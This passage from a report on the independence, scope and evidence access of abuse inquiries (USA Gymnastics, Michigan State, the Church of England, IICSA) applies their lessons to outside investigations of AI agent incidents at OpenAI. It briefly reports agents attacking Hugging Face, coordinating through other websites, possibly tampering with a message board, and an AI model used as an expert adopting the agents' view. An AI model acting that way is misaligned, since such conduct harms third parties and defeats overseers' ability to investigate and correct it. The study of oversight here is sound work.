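To reach Nassar's survivors, the investigators set up a telephone hotline, approached the survivors' lawyers and took training from RAINN, an organisation that supports victims of sexual violence. In mid-September they published an open letter as a full-page advertisement in *USA Today*. Survivors of other abuse in sport spoke to them, but Nassar's survivors declined, so the investigators had to rely on those survivors' earlier public statements, including the ones at his sentencing.

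McPhee and Dowden attributed the refusal to "lingering concerns about our independence" and distrust of the sports bodies. The Committee's leaders emphasised a legal concern instead. In an article carried by Infobae, the incoming chair, Susanne Lyons, said the survivors' lawyer feared that anything they told the firm might affect future litigation. The lawyer had also questioned the firm's independence because the Committee had taken so long to hire it, and said that investigations by big law firms for sports bodies had been "incompetent, self-serving and secret".

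These reasons overlap. The Committee was facing lawsuits over the abuse and had selected the people who now wanted to interview the survivors. Ropes & Gray's own conditions may have increased the legal risk. Because the firm was not acting as anyone's lawyer, its interview notes may not have been privileged, and the sports bodies' defence lawyers might have been able to demand them. That autumn, more than seven months into the investigation, the Committee's chairman promised that interviews would not prejudice any litigation, but when asked how this would work, he said it was for the lawyers to figure out.

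A Michigan investigation offers the best evidence of what might have earned the survivors' trust. On 27 January 2018, six days before the Committee hired Ropes & Gray, the state's attorney general announced an investigation of Michigan State University and appointed William Forsyth to lead it as special counsel. The university's trustees had asked for the investigation, as the Committee had asked for its own, but they could not choose, direct or dismiss the investigator. Forsyth's team interviewed more than 280 survivors, or in some cases a parent. It also held meetings to keep survivors informed, and it had the power to bring criminal charges.

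This comparison is imperfect because the attorney general's office had just prosecuted Nassar successfully, so many survivors already had reason to trust it. We cannot tell how much of the difference came from Forsyth's appointment and how much from that history. State control also limited what Forsyth could publish. Because charges against three university employees were pending, he could release only an outline of his findings, whereas Ropes & Gray published a 233-page report.

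Still, the Committee could have asked a retired judge or another outsider to choose the investigator from names acceptable to the survivors' lawyers. It could also have started in 2016, let survivors comment on the terms, and put the protection against legal harm in writing before the first interview. The hotline and the training were sensible, but they did not address the survivors' main objections, which were to who had hired the firm and when.

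The loss was practical as well as symbolic, because Ropes & Gray needed the kind of testimony that survivors gave Forsyth's team. Thirteen of the survivors whom that team interviewed said they had told a named university employee about the abuse around the time it happened, in one case as early as 1997. People who doubt an investigator's independence may withhold evidence, which leaves even a fair investigator less informed.

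### Michigan State's medical experts

In April 2014, Amanda Thomashow, a patient, reported that Nassar had sexually assaulted her during an appointment for hip pain. The university's Title IX office, which handles complaints of sex discrimination and sexual misconduct under federal law, assigned the case to one of its staff, Kristine Moore. The review was internal, so it had little independence by any test. But Forsyth found no evidence that Moore acted in bad faith or had prejudged the case, and he attributed the failure largely to how she used experts.

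Nassar said he had been performing a legitimate medical technique. Moore could not judge this herself, so she consulted three doctors at the university's College of Osteopathic Medicine. All three had studied, worked or taught with Nassar, and one, Brooke Lemmen, was a close friend. Three days before Moore formally interviewed Thomashow, Nassar emailed Lemmen his version of the complaint and suggested that Thomashow had misread his interest in a photograph on social media. Moore did not know they were in contact.

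She also failed to ask the doctors the right question. Thomashow had described specific movements of Nassar's hand that did not belong in the treatment. Moore's notes suggest she did not pass this description on, and all three doctors later said they had never heard it. Instead, she asked them about the technique Nassar claimed to have used, and they told her it was legitimate. One of them, Lisa DeStefano, later told investigators she had thought her role was to defend the technique.

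The university cleared Nassar, and he went on to assault other patients. All three doctors backed away from their opinions once they learned what Thomashow had actually alleged. Moore has continued to defend her choice of experts, saying everyone agreed the treatment was medically legitimate. But they were judging Nassar's account, and the three doctors' opinions were not independent because all three were his colleagues. Forsyth concluded that the result would probably have been different if Moore had consulted doctors without ties to Nassar or the clinic, or had described the allegation accurately.

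The second of those errors would also have misled an outside expert. An investigator therefore needs to give experts the complainant's full account, and should publish the question put to them along with their answer. Investigators should do the same when they use AI models as experts, since GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the agents' point of view, much as Nassar's colleagues had adopted his.

### A board that its overseers could dismiss

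In 2021, the Archbishops' Council, a charity that coordinates the Church of England's national work, created an Independent Safeguarding Board to scrutinise how the Church's national staff handled abuse cases and to help design a more independent body to replace the board. In June 2023 the Council dismissed all the board's members. *Review of the Independent Safeguarding Board* (Wilkinson, 2023) attributed the board's collapse mainly to how the Council had set it up.

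The Archbishop of Canterbury wanted the board quickly, and the official who designed it had at most two and a half months, during a pandemic lockdown. The board's members appeared independent. The first chair told the General Synod, the Church's legislature, that they had no connection to the Church, and the panel that recruited them included two people from the survivor community. But the three members worked part-time under individual contracts that the Council could end on two weeks' notice. The Council also paid for the board and employed its administrator.

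Nobody had settled where the board's "operational independence" stopped and the Council's authority began. This uncertainty became a crisis after the first chair stepped back over data breaches and later resigned. In March 2023, the Council appointed an acting chair without consulting the other two members. The acting chair already led another of the Church's safeguarding panels, which many survivors saw as a conflict of interest. The two members said that by July, 76 survivors had refused to let the acting chair see their personal data.

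The two members relied on the board's terms of reference, which set out how to appoint a chair, while the Council relied on its contracts, which let it appoint whomever it liked. Wilkinson thought that both positions had merit, which shows how badly the arrangement had been drafted. On 24 May the two members issued a formal dispute notice. A week later, the Council voted 11 to 3, with one abstention, to end the contracts unless the parties could settle. It ended them on 21 June, leaving several reviews of individual abuse cases unfinished and no working arrangements to replace them.

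Some complainants believed that the Council had closed the board to stop it from exposing senior clergy. Wilkinson found no evidence of this but credible evidence of other reasons, such as the breakdown in relationships and the Council's wish to move on to a permanent body. She thought it "unsurprising" that people whose cases were under review suspected otherwise. If an organisation can dismiss its overseer, outsiders cannot easily tell a justified dismissal from an attempt to silence criticism, so even a Council acting in good faith was bound to lose trust by using that power.

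The Council did have a legitimate concern. Its members were the trustees of a charity, and its auditors had told them to check that the board was using its money properly. Someone must be able to remove an investigator who wastes funds or mishandles confidential data. But that power could belong to a judge or a regulator, who would act only on grounds listed in advance and would publish the reasons.

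Sarah Wilkinson, a barrister, faced the same distrust when the Council commissioned her review. Her instructing solicitor was the Council's deputy legal adviser, and the two dismissed members declined to give evidence. They complained that nobody had consulted them about the terms and that the Council would not pay for their legal advice. Wilkinson also had not known that one of them had made a successful complaint against a member of her own chambers. The Council would have learned this if it had consulted the two members before choosing a reviewer.

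Wilkinson replied that her independence depended on how she weighed the evidence, not on whether these witnesses took part. Her findings support this, since she held the Council principally responsible for the structural failures. But she accepted that their evidence would have made her account more detailed and nuanced. Like Ropes & Gray, she was willing to criticise the body that hired her, but could not convince some of the most important witnesses of this.

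The table sets these inquiries beside Forsyth's and the OpenAI investigation.

| Test | Ropes & Gray (2018) | Safeguarding Board (2021–23) | Forsyth (2018) | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed? | The Olympic Committee's board | The Archbishops' Council | Michigan's attorney general | OpenAI, by agreement |
| Who paid? | The Olympic Committee | The Archbishops' Council | The state | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models |
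| What ties? | No work for either sports body before, or for years after | None declared at first; the acting chair led another church panel | None reported | METR needs access in future |
| Who directed the work? | The firm | Disputed | The special counsel | The investigators, within OpenAI's limits |
| Who could end it? | Not covered by the six conditions | The Council, on two weeks' notice | Not the university | OpenAI, by ceasing to cooperate |
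| Which experts? | Forensic firm engaged by the Committee | Lawyers chosen by the board | A physician from outside the university | Agents running on OpenAI's own model |

Forsyth's investigation was the most independent because a public official had appointed him, so the university had no control over his pay or his job. A contract can give a privately appointed investigator some of this protection, but each missing clause leaves a gap. The investigator's reputation does not fill that gap, as the later dispute over Louis Freeh's independence at Penn State showed.

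### Three hard cases

The definition of independence rules out any reward from the organisation. It is harder to apply when an investigator is unpaid but needs the company's goodwill. METR is in this position because only a few companies build the most advanced models, whereas a law firm that offends one client can find others.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, chiefly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The essay responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, somewhat like government supervisors inside banks. The comparison is weak if the company can dismiss the evaluators, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. SE Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,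 and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

The criticism of access is right. Future access is a reward that a company can withhold, so METR does not fully meet the definition of independence, however honest its staff are. Its work still has value, since its investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. One partial remedy would be to assign incident investigations to people who do not hope to test the company's next model.

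A company could give a paid investigator a fixed contract that it cannot cancel and deposit the whole fee with a third party on the first day. That investigator would have less to fear from the company than an unpaid one who hopes to be invited back. Independence depends on whether the company can still change the investigator's prospects after seeing where the inquiry is heading.

Even with an irrevocable contract, the company could choose an investigator known to be lenient, or honour the contract but stop supplying evidence. The Church's safeguarding board started work without an information-sharing agreement, which delayed its scrutiny of the Church. Wilkinson found that the Council had not intended to frustrate the board, but that its poor arrangements had done so. An irrevocable contract therefore needs to be accompanied by an equally firm duty on the company to cooperate. It also needs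 some way to extend the work without the company's approval, since inquiries often outgrow their original plans, as the one at OpenAI did.

An employee on loan to the investigation knows where the records are and which explanations make sense, but if they expect to return to the company, they have a reason not to upset it. While the Church's safeguarding board was being set up, a member of the national safeguarding team worked for it two and a half days a week. That team was one of the bodies the board was meant to scrutinise. Wilkinson credited the secondee's efforts and did not accuse them of anything improper.

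A former employee who has no right to return and holds no shares is a safer choice, but may have helped build the system under investigation or may bear a grudge. It would be reasonable to let such a person locate records and explain how the system works, but not decide the findings about former colleagues. Someone whose salary the company still pays is not independent at all.

### The expertise objection

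Strict tests of independence might exclude everyone who is competent to investigate. Few people can interpret the behaviour of an advanced AI agent, and many of them have worked for AI companies or have friends there. An investigator chosen only for independence could miss what an insider would notice, or believe a technical excuse that an insider would reject.

The Michigan case is the best answer to this. Nassar's specialty was narrow, but Forsyth's team found a qualified outsider, Kenneth Lossing, a past president of the American Academy of Osteopathy. Lossing agreed that internal treatment could be legitimate in rare circumstances. He explained when a doctor should consider it and said that it required informed consent, full medical records and normally a chaperone. Nassar had ignored these protocols. The colleagues whom Moore consulted in 2014 also knew the field, but they knew and trusted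 Nassar. An investigation needs experts who know the field, and it is better if they don't know the person under investigation.

Wilkinson went further and advised the Church of England to have outside consultants set up its next safeguarding body. The consultants would need safeguarding experience but no prior knowledge of the Church, provided they had enough time to learn. A report to the Church by Alexis Jay, who had chaired the national inquiry into child sexual abuse, recommended a new independent body for safeguarding and scrutiny.

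The objection is stronger for AI than for medicine, because much of what an investigator needs to know about a model exists only inside the company that trained it, whereas Lossing could draw on the shared knowledge of his profession. But the company's engineers can supply that knowledge as witnesses, as OpenAI's researchers did, without helping to decide the findings.

Wilkinson's condition about time affects who can investigate. A six-day inquiry has to rely on people who already know the field and probably the company, while a six-month one can also use security engineers, statisticians and academics who start with less knowledge of the company and fewer ties to it. If a question requires someone with close ties to the company, the investigator can disclose those ties and add a second expert with ties to the other side. After the attack on Hugging Face, the second expert could have been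 an engineer chosen by Hugging Face.

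## Scope: which questions the investigator may ask

Even an investigator with no ties to the organisation can answer only the questions in the terms of reference. The scope is the part of those terms that sets out what the investigator may examine. It has five elements, and whoever sets them can influence the result of the inquiry without changing the findings.

| Element | What it decides | How it can steer the result |
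|---|---|---|
| Dates | Which period the investigator examines | A late start leaves out early warnings; an early end leaves out failed repairs |
| Organisations | Whose conduct is open to question | Blame settles on the bodies inside the scope, even if others knew more |
| People | Whose actions and testimony count | Senior staff escape scrutiny, or victims outside the list never reveal a pattern |
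| Types of question | Whether to establish what happened, who knew, why it happened or what should change | A report can describe a failure fully without saying who allowed it |
| Power to widen | Who may change the other four, and on what grounds | Evidence that points outside the scope goes no further |

A report written under narrow terms may be entirely accurate and still mislead, because readers tend to assume that problems it doesn't mention didn't occur. If a report mentions no misconduct by senior managers, readers need to know whether the investigator was free to ask about them. OpenAI limited the dates and questions its outside investigators could cover, but it did let them list what they could not examine.

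### Two narrow inquiries at USA Gymnastics

On 17 June 2015, a coach told USA Gymnastics that Nassar's treatment had made one of her gymnasts uncomfortable, and named two others who might feel the same. Steve Penny, its chief executive, consulted the organisation's lawyer. On 3 July, USA Gymnastics hired Fran Sepler, a workplace investigator who had experience interviewing survivors of sexual abuse and no earlier connection to the organisation. According to McPhee and Dowden, her task was to interview the gymnasts who had raised concerns and assess whether USA Gymnastics should report Nassar to law enforcement.

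By then the coach had passed on a fourth name. Sepler interviewed only two of the four. McPhee and Dowden found no evidence that she contacted one of the others, who has since said publicly that Nassar abused her. They also found no evidence that anyone tried to arrange an interview with the fourth gymnast. Sepler thought her first interview was inconclusive. The second gymnast she interviewed had received few treatments from Nassar but suggested a fifth gymnast, who gave the decisive evidence. Sepler judged the fifth gymnast's account an unambiguous claim of sexual abuse and recommended telling law enforcement immediately. USA Gymnastics contacted the FBI on 27 July, forty days after the coach's first call.

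The gymnast who had suggested this witness also phoned USA Gymnastics the day after her own interview to add details. Soon after, Sepler sent her a text message warning of "risks in sharing information at this point". The gymnast took this as an attempt to silence her. Sepler denied that this was her intention and said USA Gymnastics had told her the gymnast wanted to start her own inquiry. McPhee and Dowden could not confirm this explanation.

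The question USA Gymnastics gave Sepler was as limited as the list of witnesses. After deciding to report Nassar, it did not investigate how he had been able to treat a gymnast alone in a hotel room at a world championship. He kept his access to girls at Michigan State, a gymnastics club and a high school for another fourteen months. A short inquiry can be a reasonable first step, but this one delayed the call to law enforcement, and USA Gymnastics did not follow it with a broader one until the newspapers had the story.

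In November 2016, the board hired Deborah Daniels, a former US attorney. USA Gymnastics (2017) described her work as a review of its "policies, procedures and guidelines regarding sexual misconduct and abuse". She worked with Praesidium, a firm that specialises in preventing child sexual abuse. Her report, published in June 2017, made 70 recommendations. According to NAFUSA's *Deborah Daniels Issues Report on USA Gymnastics* (2017), she called for "a complete cultural change" but not for changes of personnel. NAFUSA is an association of former US attorneys that Daniels had once led.

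John Manly, a lawyer for many of Nassar's accusers, called the report a public relations ploy meant to divert attention from who at USA Gymnastics had known about the abuse, according to NBC News' *USA Gymnastics Failed to Protect Athletes From Sex Abuse*. Nobody has proved that motive, and Manly was speaking for his clients, but the review left the question of who had known unanswered. In May 2017, Daniels gathered information from a policy panel co-chaired by Paul Parilla, the chairman of the board. Penny had told Parilla privately in June 2015 that a young gymnast had raised concerns about Nassar. The policy review could treat Parilla as an adviser, even though an inquiry into who knew about the abuse would have had to question him as a witness.

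### How the Olympic Committee's mandate grew

In February 2018, the US Olympic Committee asked Ropes & Gray to find out when people at the committee or USA Gymnastics "first became aware of any evidence" against Nassar, how much they had learned and how they had responded. USA Gymnastics had not asked Daniels to investigate this. The mandate later grew to cover why the abuse had continued for so long, including failures of oversight and cultural conditions across Olympic sports.

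Under the original mandate, McPhee and Dowden could have found that the Committee's chief executive kept the allegations to himself. The wider mandate also let them examine how USA Gymnastics had handled complaints about three coaches, Marvin Sharp, Bill McCabe and Doug Boger. They found that it had ignored credible reports and made complainants meet procedural requirements that blocked or delayed action. They also found that the Committee had left child protection to each sport's governing body and could not know whether those bodies had effective policies. These findings matter to athletes in other sports, whom the original mandate would hardly have helped.

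Asking about culture and systems risks spreading blame over so many institutions that no one is held responsible. McPhee and Dowden largely avoided this by also tracing individual decisions, and they wrote that the number of failures did not excuse any of the people or bodies involved. The firm had sole discretion to decide what was relevant, and if an organisation withheld something as irrelevant, the investigators could say so in public. This is a useful protection because an organisation that decides what is relevant can narrow the scope one document at a time.

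However, the Committee did not ask the firm for recommendations. This is defensible, because former prosecutors may be good at establishing facts but know little about designing a complaints system. The problem was that USA Gymnastics received Daniels's recommendations more than seventeen months before Ropes & Gray published its account of what had gone wrong. When it released her report, USA Gymnastics announced that its board had approved a new policy containing many of her proposals. Better rules were no doubt needed, but they could not by themselves deal with executives who had kept a credible allegation secret. An investigator who makes no recommendations can still list the failures that any later reform must address.

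### What the Church of England counted

An inquiry's rules for what to count can also make its findings misleading. In 2007, after several prosecutions of clergy, the Church of England began its Past Cases Review. Each diocese appointed an independent reviewer to examine a list of known cases and the personnel files of clergy and of employees in contact with children. The official figures are in *Reviews of safeguarding practice*, part of the 2020 report on the Church by the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), the statutory inquiry for England and Wales. Reviewers read more than 40,000 files and identified 13 cases that required formal action. They referred 11 to outside authorities and recommended church discipline in the other two.

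In 2010 the Church of England reported 13 cases from a review of 40,000 files, which suggested about one case for every 3,000 files. But the review was meant to find people who still posed a risk and had not been dealt with, so the 13 cases did not measure how much abuse had occurred. Bishops also chose to leave out cases they already knew about, according to Christian Today's *Church review of abuse cases failed to show full picture*. *Report finds that Church of England played down the extent of child abuse allegations* (Rudgard, 2018) put the number before those cases were removed at close to 100. The large number of files made the small number of cases look even more reassuring. The Tablet later described all 40,000 as files "relating to abuse", although reviewers had searched personnel files in general.

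In 2016, the Church asked a team led by Roger Singleton, a safeguarding specialist, to examine the review. The team's 2018 report found several flaws:

- Dioceses did not know whether to include parish employees and volunteers.
- Some had trouble finding files, and reviewers complained about the quality of the records.
- Reviewers had little or no contact with survivors.
- The form for reporting statistics arrived after many dioceses had started or almost finished, and its instructions were ambiguous.

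Rudgard reported that the Church had played down the problem to protect its reputation, but Singleton said he had found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead, according to Church Times' *Singleton recommends seven dioceses revisit past-cases review* (2018). Either way, the effect was misleading, and Rowan Williams, Archbishop of Canterbury during the review, later accepted that the review gave the Church "a clearer bill of health than was really appropriate".

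The Church then commissioned a second review with a broader remit, which covered harm to adults as well as children and included allegations of domestic abuse (Church of England, *Past Cases Review 2 (PCR2)*, 2022). Independent safeguarding professionals were to read every file that might contain a concern about a living member of the clergy or church officer. Leaving out clergy and officers who had died makes sense when the aim is to protect people now, but it meant the second review could not measure past abuse either.

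The remedy is to publish the number of files read, concerns found, cases already known, new cases and cases referred. Investigators of AI agents need to do the same. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents, but that total depends on how serious an incident had to be to be counted.

### The cost of an unlimited scope

IICSA had the opposite problem, because its scope was so broad. The home secretary, Theresa May, announced it in July 2014, and it gained statutory powers the following February. IICSA's *Independent Panel Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse Terms of Reference* (2015) required it to consider how far "State and non-State institutions" had failed to protect children. The examples included government departments, police forces, schools, churches, political parties and the armed services. The terms set no start date for the period it could examine. They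 excluded abuse within families, with a sensible exception for cases in which a child had told someone at an institution who then failed to act.

The first two chairs left within months. Their successor, the New Zealand judge Lowell Goddard, wrote that the lack of leadership had prevented any "initial scoping" of the task (Goddard, *Written evidence submitted by Hon Dame Lowell Goddard QC*). She resigned in August 2016. In a memo to Parliament, she blamed the inquiry's "boundless compass" and lack of time limits (Public Sector Executive, *Departing judge says child abuse inquiry has 'inherent problem'*, 2016). The government defended the terms in the House of Lords by saying that both Goddard and the new chair, Alexis Jay, had agreed to them (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse*, 2016).

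The inquiry's broad terms also left a basic disagreement unsettled. Goddard and the inquiry's lawyers wanted a forensic investigation of past abuse, while the other panel members preferred to check whether institutions now met child-protection standards. The Home Affairs Committee's *The work of the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse* (2016) suggested dividing the inquiry along these lines. The first public hearing took place three months later, two years after the inquiry gained its powers.

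The scope does not explain all of this. Less than a week before Goddard resigned, the inquiry's secretary had raised concerns about her professionalism and competence, and the inquiry had struggled to find a building for its hearings. Goddard also had an interest in blaming the terms of reference. Jay kept those terms, along with all 13 investigations then under way. She called the inquiry's breadth a "virtue", according to The Telegraph's *Alexis Jay* (2016), and declined to split it.

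IICSA used case studies to make its broad scope manageable. Its *The background to this Inquiry and its methodology* (2022) describes how the inquiry chose them by considering whether a situation was typical of a wider pattern, whether it could practically examine the evidence, whether hearings might damage a police investigation, and whether the conclusions would still be relevant. To study the Anglican Church, for example, the inquiry examined the diocese of Chichester and the response to allegations against one bishop, Peter Ball. An expert also analysed 16 recent case files from four dioceses.

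This method examines cases in depth, but it can't show how common a failure is. Even if the 16 files had been a random sample and the expert had found no fault in any of them, up to about 17% of all cases could still have been mishandled, at 95% confidence. The choice of cases can also affect the result, so it helps that IICSA had published criteria for choosing them.

IICSA completed 15 investigations, with 725 witnesses and 325 days of hearings, and published its final report in October 2022, more than seven and a half years after it gained statutory powers. Recent statutory inquiries in Britain have taken nearly five years on average, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025). BBC News' *Child sex abuse* put IICSA's cost at £186.6 million. The government had put it at £152 million up to September 2020, in an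 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*.

Some of that money paid for work that a narrower inquiry would not have done. More than 6,200 survivors described their experiences to IICSA's Truth Project, which did not question or test their accounts. Ireton (2025), a researcher at Nottingham Trent University, distinguishes inquiries that establish facts from those that develop policy and those that hear people's experiences, and argues that an inquiry takes longer and costs more when its main purpose isn't named. IICSA tried to do all three. An investigation of one AI incident should mainly establish facts. A general inquiry into how AI companies control their agents would be more like IICSA and would need published criteria for choosing its cases.

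### When the investigator may widen the inquiry

The people writing an inquiry's terms cannot draw the right boundaries at the start because they do not yet know what happened, so someone needs the power to change the terms later. In Britain, ministers have that power. UK Parliament's *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024) reports a call for inquiries to have timescales. The government agreed that ministers could set an indicative deadline, which a chair would need permission to exceed, for instance when new evidence opened another line of inquiry. But it refused to let chairs veto changes to their terms. This arrangement is weak when ministers' own departments are under investigation, as they were in IICSA, and it would be weaker still if a company could change the terms of an inquiry into itself.

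A better rule would let the investigator extend the dates or questions without permission if evidence already gathered shows one of two things:

- The investigator cannot answer an existing question reliably within the current limits.
- The same failure began earlier, lasted longer or involved more people than the terms assumed.

The investigator would publish a notice explaining the change and the extra time needed. Adding a new subject would require agreement from the commissioning body, or from an outside referee if the commissioning body was itself under investigation. This limit follows a warning by the same Lords committee against adding wider policy areas to an inquiry. *Public inquiries*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, quotes the warning. Anyone who narrowed the scope would have to publish the reasons.

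Under this rule, the outside investigators at OpenAI could have moved the end date from 13 July to 20 July to check whether agents had tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied it. They could also have gone back to the first warning signs in May.

Delay is the most obvious objection, and IICSA shows that it is serious. The investigator should answer the original questions on time and any added ones in a second report. The terms could allow one extension of up to half the original period and require approval for any more time. Some discoveries call for a referral instead of a wider inquiry. IICSA's terms required it to send every allegation of child abuse to the police, and material about Scotland or Northern Ireland to the authorities there. When abuse in football came to light in late 2016, IICSA asked the Football Association for the findings of its own review before deciding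 whether to do more. Evidence that someone is in danger should go to the authorities at once, whatever the inquiry's scope. Doing this would have shortened the forty-day delay at USA Gymnastics.

Extensions also cost money, but so does repeating a narrow inquiry. Over fifteen years, the Church of England paid for a first review, an examination of that review, and then a second review. The commissioning body should set aside a reserve for extensions before work begins, because if the organisation has to approve the money later, it can stop an extension by refusing to pay.

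The hardest objection is that extending the scope can be unfair to people who did not expect the inquiry to cover them. An engineer may have spoken freely about the attack on Hugging Face, without a lawyer, because they believed earlier training work was out of scope. When the investigator extends the dates, that engineer should receive notice, a chance to correct earlier evidence, and time to answer any criticism before publication. IICSA sent warning letters and considered the replies before finishing its reports.

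Notice cannot help people who have died. In 2020, a member of the House of Lords called IICSA a "macabre, quasi-criminal trial of the dead" (Parallel Parliament, 2020). IICSA examined what institutions had known and done about allegations against individuals, and did not set out to decide whether the allegations were true. This reduces the unfairness but does not remove it, because criticising an institution for ignoring an allegation still harms the reputation of the person accused.

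The original terms of an AI investigation should cover what happened, who knew and why it happened, even if someone else makes recommendations later. No rule for extending the terms can make up for leaving out the central question. The rule described above would not have let OpenAI's investigators ask how training had produced the agents' behaviour, because that was a separate subject which OpenAI had excluded from the start.

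## Access to documents and witnesses

Broad terms of reference are of little use if the investigator cannot see the evidence. This table lists five levels of access to documents, and the organisation gives up some control at each step down.

| Level of access | What the organisation can still hide | How an investigator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers to questions | Anything the question does not squarely cover | Other people's records contradict the answer |
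| Documents the organisation selects | Whatever it leaves out or buries among irrelevant files | Some documents refer to others that are missing |
| Documents that match agreed search terms | Records that use other words, sit in other accounts or no longer exist | The other party to a message still has a copy |
| Direct search of the archive | Records that somebody destroyed, moved or never made | Gaps in a series, handwritten notes, witnesses |
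| Subpoena or seizure | Records destroyed before the order arrived, and privileged ones | Sworn testimony, a judge's inspection |

An investigator may have more access to some people's records than to others'. Ropes & Gray used search terms to search records at the US Olympic Committee and USA Gymnastics, which had both promised to cooperate, but it could not compel anyone to cooperate. McPhee and Dowden list those who refused to hand over documents. They include the FBI, the governing bodies for diving, pentathlon and surfing, and the US Center for SafeSport, which handles abuse complaints in Olympic sport. Bela and Martha Karolyi, who owned the national gymnastics team's training ranch, also refused. Publishing the refusals let readers see where the evidence was incomplete.

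### Written answers

A written answer can be accurate and still leave out what matters. In February 2018, USA Gymnastics told the leaders of a congressional subcommittee that it had "not used NDAs in conjunction with any investigation" (an NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, is a contract to keep something secret). Fourteen months earlier, it had signed one with a gymnast who had survived Nassar's abuse. The answer may have been literally true, since that agreement settled a legal claim. The subcommittee could see the omission only because the gymnast's December 2017 lawsuit had made the agreement public.

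Members of Congress have had similar trouble with OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent the company on 29 October. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning these warnings, which the lawmakers learned about from a newspaper. Whether the omission was evasive depends partly on what the earlier letter asked.

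People who write such questions therefore depend heavily on what outsiders have already found. A letter from Representative Casar's office about the Hugging Face attack drew on disclosures by Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate. That question relied on researchers who had investigated the hijacking of a German website and suggested that OpenAI had known by June.

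Drafting questions more precisely helps to some extent. "Did anyone raise concerns?" is easy to answer vaguely. A request to list every written warning about monitoring since 1 January, with its date and recipients, is harder to answer selectively, especially if a named executive must certify that the list is complete. But the investigator still sees only the organisation's description of its records.

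### Documents the organisation selects

When Michigan State's trustees asked the state attorney general to investigate in January 2018, they promised to "fully cooperate". The university then handed over tens of thousands of pages and boasted of the number. Forsyth complained that the pages included the university's bed bug policy, restaurant coupons and seemingly endless duplicate emails from news-clipping services. His lawyers reviewed about 105,000 documents in all.

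Material that an organisation has left out is much harder to notice than irrelevant material, which wastes time but is easy to recognise. A study of the Catholic Church in Germany shows how much such omissions can undermine even careful research. The German Bishops' Conference commissioned the study from a group of universities led by the psychiatrist Harald Dreßing, and published it in September 2018. It covered 38,156 personnel files from all 27 dioceses and identified 1,670 clerics, or 4.4%, who had been accused of abusing a total of 3,677 children between 1946 and 2014.

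Diocesan staff, or lawyers working for the dioceses, read each original file and entered the details on a questionnaire. Dreßing and his colleagues received only the anonymous results, so they could not go back and check whether a reader had misunderstood a euphemism or skipped a page. They could count accusations, but because the data did not identify anyone, they could not establish which bishop had moved an accused priest to another parish or hold any individual responsible.

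The researchers checked the files for gaps in two ways. They asked the dioceses about destroyed records, and two acknowledged that files had been destroyed. They also compared the files with compensation claims victims had made to the Church. In about half of these cases, the accused priest's file contained no sign of the accusation. The true number of abusers was therefore probably well above 1,670, as the researchers stressed.

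The bishops had originally planned a different study, for which they engaged Christian Pfeiffer, the director of a criminological institute in Lower Saxony, in 2011. Retired judges and prosecutors were to help examine the files. The bishops cancelled the contract in January 2013. Pfeiffer said they had demanded control over what he published and whom he employed. The bishops denied censorship and said he had destroyed their trust in him.

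Some German priests reasonably objected to strangers reading their personnel files, which can contain medical details, family troubles and false accusations. Anonymous questionnaires protected the priests' privacy but also shielded the bishops from scrutiny. The researchers could instead have read the original files under a duty of confidentiality, on Church premises if necessary, and removed the names of uninvolved people before publishing.

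If an organisation insists on selecting the files itself, the investigator should at least have the right to open a random sample and repeat the selection. A comparable test at OpenAI showed that the company's first selection of transcripts covered only about 30% of the attack.

### Search terms and a missing email

Most large organisations have too many emails to read, so investigators usually agree on search terms for finding relevant documents. Ropes & Gray drafted its own broad list of terms, which applied to specified email accounts and central files. The Olympic Committee handed over almost 30,000 documents in response. USA Gymnastics handed over about 1.3 million, which the investigators sorted with software that ranks documents by likely relevance.

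USA Gymnastics had worked with Nassar for decades, while the Committee had few dealings with him, so this difference does not mean that the Committee was hiding something. A large total is not evidence of openness either, as the bed-bug policy shows.

Search terms work badly when people avoid naming the subject. Steve Penny, the chief executive of USA Gymnastics, emailed colleagues in July 2015 to set out what lawyers would tell Nassar, whom he called "the interested party". When Penny arranged to discuss the case with the Olympic Committee's head of security that September, they referred in their emails to "the FBI issue". A search for Nassar's name alone would have missed both. Investigators should update their search terms as they learn how people talked about the subject. At an AI company, they might add a model's internal code name or engineers' nickname for a bug.

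Investigators can also read a random sample of the documents that did not match the search terms. If they read 1,500 out of a million such documents and find nothing relevant, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.2% of the million, or 2,000 documents, are relevant. This is reassuring about the choice of terms, but no practical sample would reveal that the search had missed just one relevant email.

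In the Nassar case, Penny emailed two senior Olympic officials, Scott Blackmun and Alan Ashley, on 8 September 2015 under the subject line "FYI – Larry Nassar". This was the first time anyone had given the Committee Nassar's name in writing. USA Gymnastics gave investigators its copy on 10 May 2018. The investigators noticed that the Committee had not produced the email and asked its lawyers to look for it. It was missing from both men's accounts, although other messages from that period were still there.

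The Committee's forensic specialists could not recover the dates of the deletions. Ashley said he did not remember receiving the email. Blackmun admitted deleting it and said he may have done so on purpose, because an official had warned him about Russian hackers. He later said through his lawyer that he no longer remembered his reason.

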